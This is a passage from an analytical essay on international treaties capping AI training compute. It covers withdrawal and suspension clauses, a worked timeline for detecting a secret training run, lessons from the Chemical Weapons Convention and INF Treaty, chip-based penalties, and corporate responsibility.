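A state that wanted to build the forbidden systems would be very unlikely to surrender its chips when it withdrew. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it announced its exit from the NPT. The clause would still have some effect, because a state that refused to give up its chips would be openly violating the treaty while it was still a party, and the others would have up to a year to respond.

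Finke bases his four-month notice period on a different danger, that a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a data centre for the most advanced AI took about four months, and the fastest planned project at gigawatt scale will take twelve. If a party gives notice when construction starts, its withdrawal takes effect by the time the outsider can begin training. Four months is a fairly short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared.

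This reasoning depends on the party noticing the construction immediately. If the party needs two months to find the site, the outsider gets a two-month lead. The reasoning also does not apply to a cheating member, which may already have the building and the chips. Finke warns that construction times may fall, which would make a fixed period too long.

His suggestion to omit the withdrawal clause is risky. He bases it partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. But after a minimum term, that treaty let any party end it on two years' notice, so it is better evidence for delaying exit than for forbidding it. Without a clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would normally rule out withdrawal. If a capable outsider then appeared, a party could try to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62, which Finke thinks is a likely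 use of the article. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had left out the clause because there was no such outsider would plainly have foreseen that one might appear.

Without the withdrawal clause, Article 60 would also matter much more. In a treaty with several members, a party that found another cheating could suspend the cap but could not leave permanently unless all the others agreed.

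The two proposals disagree about exit because they concentrate on different dangers. Finke also takes the risk of human extinction seriously, but he designs his exit clause so that members can stay ahead of an outsider. The right to resume training is a real remedy for that purpose. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI would endanger everyone, whoever built it. On that view, a state that answers another's secret training run with its own makes itself less safe. How far one accepts this premise largely determines whether suspension and withdrawal, the standard remedies for cheating on a missile treaty, make sense for an AI treaty.

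### A secret training run and the legal deadlines

Suppose several states, including A and B, have agreed to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. On 1 February 2030, B secretly starts a run of 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a large run might achieve half of that. The run takes 10^25 ÷ (5,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. It passes the cap on 5 February and ends on 19 March.

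A's intelligence service learns of the run two weeks after it starts. On 15 February, when the run is already three times over the cap, A sends every notice it can. B objects on 1 March.

| Route | Step | Date | Compared with the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, dispute procedure | B must explain itself | 20 February 2030 | 27 days before |
| Scher and colleagues, inspection | B must admit inspectors, if the Council calls for an inspection on 21 February | 22 February 2030 | 25 days before |
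| Article 65, if nobody had objected | A may suspend the cap | 15 May 2030 | 8 weeks after |
| Finke, withdrawal | A leaves | 15 June 2030 | Almost 3 months after |
| Six-month withdrawal clause | A leaves | 15 August 2030 | 5 months after |
| Scher and colleagues, withdrawal | A leaves, without its large chip clusters | 15 February 2031 | 11 months after |
| Article 65, after B's objection | Conciliators must report | 30 June 2032 | 27 months after |

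A would have a good claim to "special urgency" under Article 65, but that would not help once B had objected.

Every route to suspension or withdrawal finishes after B has its model. Only the dispute procedure in Scher and colleagues is faster, and its early dates depend on the Council acting within a day, which the draft does not require. The Council must also agree to an inspection by consensus, so if B is the United States or China, it can block the inspection by refusing consent.

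A larger cluster would defeat even this procedure. The same calculation gives the length of other runs:

| H100 chips | Run at the cap, 10^24 FLOP | Run at ten times the cap, 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 7 to 8 months |
| 5,000 | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 50,000 | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

With 50,000 chips, B would finish its run before its five days to explain itself ran out. These figures are rough, and newer chips would be faster, but they show why Scher and colleagues want to permanently monitor all chips except the smallest groups, since 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the cap.

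No complaints procedure can reliably catch a training run in progress. An undeclared data centre is a better target for review because it takes months to build and remains in place afterwards. Under the International Court of Justice's Danube judgment (Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros, 1997), preparing to breach a treaty is not itself a breach, so an AI treaty would have to make the undeclared data centre a violation in its own right.

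### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a working model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, bans a whole class of weapon and has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Scher and colleagues borrowed much of their review procedure from it. The convention gives its members several ways to respond to suspected cheating:

- A member can ask another to clarify a doubtful situation, and the other must answer within ten days.
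- It can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.
- If a member does not correct a violation, the conference of all members can restrict or suspend its rights under the convention, on the Council's recommendation.
- Where a violation could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the conference can recommend collective measures such as sanctions. It refers the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

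The convention also lets members withdraw on 90 days' notice under an ordinary supreme interests clause, so they accepted strong review without giving up an easy exit.

The members have used these powers against Syria. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and return to compliance. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the conference suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the organization.

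The Syrian case differs usefully from the INF dispute. Investigators working for the treaty body established the facts, so the accusers did not have to rely only on national intelligence. Syria remained bound by the ban, and nobody else stopped observing it. If advanced AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues describe, an AI treaty would need responses like these, which put pressure on the violator while everyone else keeps to the limit.

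The model also has clear weaknesses. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did Syria little harm. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, although the rules strongly favour the requesting state. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass them, or that the accused state would demand one in return.

### A finding before any suspension

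An AI treaty could bar a party from suspending the cap over a breach until a review body has found that the breach occurred. Article 60 allows such a rule, but the drafters would have to explicitly exclude the general right to suspend.

The review body would need members or inspectors who were independent of both the accuser and the accused, which the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission lacked. It would also need a voting rule that kept the accused from blocking decisions. As long as the Council proposed by Scher and colleagues had only two members, neither could be outvoted. Their draft partly makes up for this by giving the United States and China all the technical body's data, so that each can reach its own conclusion. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them.

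Governments would object that the rule lets foreigners decide whether they must keep to a limit that a rival has broken. To address this, the drafters could let the complaining party act on its own judgment if the body had not reported within 14 days of a complaint, while holding that party responsible for any mistake. In the example, A would be free to act on 1 March, 18 days before the end of the run. But a deadline also gives the accused party a reason to delay, so the treaty should treat its refusal to admit inspectors as a finding against it.

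Secrecy is a harder problem, because A would not want to show its intelligence to a body with staff from B or B's allies. A could instead use the intelligence only to pick the site and let the inspectors gather their own evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked in a similar way. Scher and colleagues note that it used satellite images and documents from its members in the case of Iran's undeclared enrichment, and that intelligence led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea.

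Such a finding would probably attract more states than it deterred. Small states cannot monitor data centres abroad and would otherwise have to rely on a great power's claims. The great powers, whose participation matters most, have less to gain.

### A breach clause written for AI

Article 60 leaves it unclear how grave a violation must be. An AI treaty could list the acts that count as material breach, for example:

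- a training run above the cap by more than a stated margin
- an undeclared group of chips above a set size
- a refusal to admit inspectors within the time allowed
- tampering with monitoring equipment.

Such a list would make most accusations easier to judge, because inspectors who found 5,000 undeclared chips would not have to prove what B did with them. It would also settle whether verification rules are "essential" provisions. The margin would keep a company's small miscalculation from releasing every party from the cap.

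One objection is that any list will soon be out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) predicts that new training methods will overtake any fixed threshold and argues that regulators should be able to revise it quickly. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update compute thresholds without full approval from the European Parliament. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could change definitions unless the Council vetoed the change.

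Revising the treaty's thresholds quickly raises a sovereignty problem, because a state could be in material breach of a rule it never ratified. The treaty could give each party time to adapt before violating a new threshold counted as a breach. A state that still could not accept the threshold should be free to leave, which is a good reason to keep some form of withdrawal clause.

Declaring every cluster would also reveal military and intelligence sites. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though they admit that this could look unfair. Lighter checks might also make these sites the best place to hide a forbidden run, so a state with many of them would be hard to trust.

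### Inspections after notice, and exit during an open case

A state that gives notice of withdrawal can use the notice period to finish prohibited work. The obvious safeguard is a clause that keeps every inspection right in force until the last day of that period and makes any refusal of inspection a breach. Such a clause adds little to the general law, but it would stop the state from claiming that its notice had changed its duties.

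The Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own consequences for withdrawal, so the parties could also agree that after a state leaves, inspectors will keep monitoring the chips it obtained as a member. Governments would probably resist strongly, because a state that leaves for security reasons will not want a rival's inspectors in its data centres. The drafters could reply that other members supplied or permitted those chips on the condition of monitoring. That argument is reasonable for imported chips but weak for chips the state made itself.

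Technical locks would depend less on goodwill. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing a licence, switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or key facilities located in third countries. Finke mentions a similar arrangement but does not assume it will exist. These measures could enforce a treaty faster than any court. But they would also let a rival damage a country's economy in an unrelated crisis, as the security services of both great powers would surely point out. Such locks might deter more states from joining the treaty than any of the legal clauses would.

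A treaty could also bar a state from leaving while a complaint against it is open. Like the Ottawa Convention's rule for states at war, this restriction would depend on a simple fact.

Rivals could easily abuse such an extension, however, by filing repeated complaints to keep B in the treaty for years. To prevent this, the treaty could allow only one extension of perhaps 60 days, which would end as soon as inspectors had full access. The extension should bind only the accused party, so that A could still leave if the review failed.

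A state determined to leave can ignore the rule, as North Korea arguably ignored its notice period. But the rule would at least make clear that the state had left unlawfully, so the other parties could treat it as still bound and would not have to argue for years about whether it was a member.

### Responses short of suspension

The treaty could give members penalties to use before suspending the cap. The Council that Scher and colleagues propose could order extra monitoring, require a violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions and recommend protective actions. Members could then fit the response to the violation, which would reduce the risk of a minor breach ending the treaty.

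These penalties would work only if members withheld something the violator still wanted, which the United States mostly could not do under New START. Advanced chips are more promising as leverage because their supply chain is concentrated and they must be regularly replaced with better ones. Members could stop deliveries within days and resume them once the violator complied.

This leverage is very uneven. A country without chip factories would feel the loss at once, while the United States and China could hold out much longer. States that depend on imports might refuse to join a treaty that made them easier to punish. Scher and colleagues answer that members could keep using AI chips under supervision, so outsiders would face worse restrictions. That would persuade many smaller states, but only if the chip producers enforced those restrictions against their own customers.

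A government that feared falling behind would also object to keeping to the cap while the violator uses its new model. The treaty could let the other parties ask for a temporary, monitored increase in their own limits. Anyone who shares the premise of Scher and colleagues would reject this and prefer to make the violator stop using the model.

Military action is the most extreme response in the draft. The argument for it is that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter may extend to pre-emptive action against the development of superintelligence. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one on any ordinary reading. Treaty members might consent in advance to some measures against themselves, but they cannot consent on behalf of a state that never joined. The draft requires the acting state to publish its reasons, but the Council would review the strike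 only after it had happened, and the intelligence behind it might be as disputed as that on the 9M729 missile. The explicit rules are meant to deter violators and limit abuse. They might also discourage states from joining, since a member would accept in advance that its rivals may attack its data centres and that it may not retaliate against a measured attack.

A first treaty would do best to list undeclared clusters as a breach, deny the accused state a veto over inspections, and use chip restrictions as the main penalty. Suspension could follow a finding of breach or a missed deadline. These clauses rely on practices that already exist in some form. Permanent inspection after exit, technical locks and agreed military strikes would require states to trust or submit to others far more than any state did in the arms control treaties discussed earlier.

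### Where the comparison with arms control fails

A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres is as dangerous after ten years as when it was built, but a fixed compute cap permits more capable AI each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10^25. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, may alone have cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

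Parties could therefore obey the cap and still defeat its purpose. The legal remedies for cheating would not help, because nobody would have broken a provision. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by also restricting research into better training methods. A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count. A small team can develop an idea on ordinary computers, and their proposal relies heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

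Violations are harder to recognize with AI because it has ordinary civilian uses. A chip cluster that serves customers by day can train a model at night, whereas the INF Treaty banned a weapon with no civilian purpose. War on the Rocks cites these civilian uses as one reason cheating would be hard to detect, and adds that great powers will be reluctant to accept limits while the military value of AI is uncertain.

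The results of a violation are also harder to undo. Under the INF Treaty, Russia could have returned to compliance by destroying its missiles in front of inspectors. B could delete its model in front of inspectors but keep a copy on a few disks. A right to suspend the treaty until the violator complies depends on the other parties being able to tell when it has complied. An AI treaty would need a different test of compliance, such as monitoring B's large clusters closely enough to show that B was not running the forbidden model.

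The role of companies may be the largest difference. Governments decide whether to build missiles, even if private firms make them, but private companies now carry out most of the largest AI training runs, sometimes in several countries at once. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, and their draft makes each state responsible for preventing the part that happens on its territory.

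A company could violate the treaty without its government's knowledge. If a company in B secretly trained a model above the cap, A would have to show that B had ordered the run, or that the treaty made B responsible for failing to prevent it. Without a clear rule, B could blame the company and deny any breach. But if every corporate violation automatically counted as a material breach, one firm could bring down the treaty. A sensible rule would give the government a few days to stop the run, hand over the evidence and punish the company, and would treat its failure to do so as the breach.

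Companies also have trade secrets that inspectors might reveal to competitors. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention raise a similar problem for chemical companies, but the value of an AI model is concentrated in a file that someone could copy. Inspectors would need ways to check how a cluster was being used without access to the model. Scher and colleagues think this will require new technology, and that until it is ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or the chips would have to be switched off.
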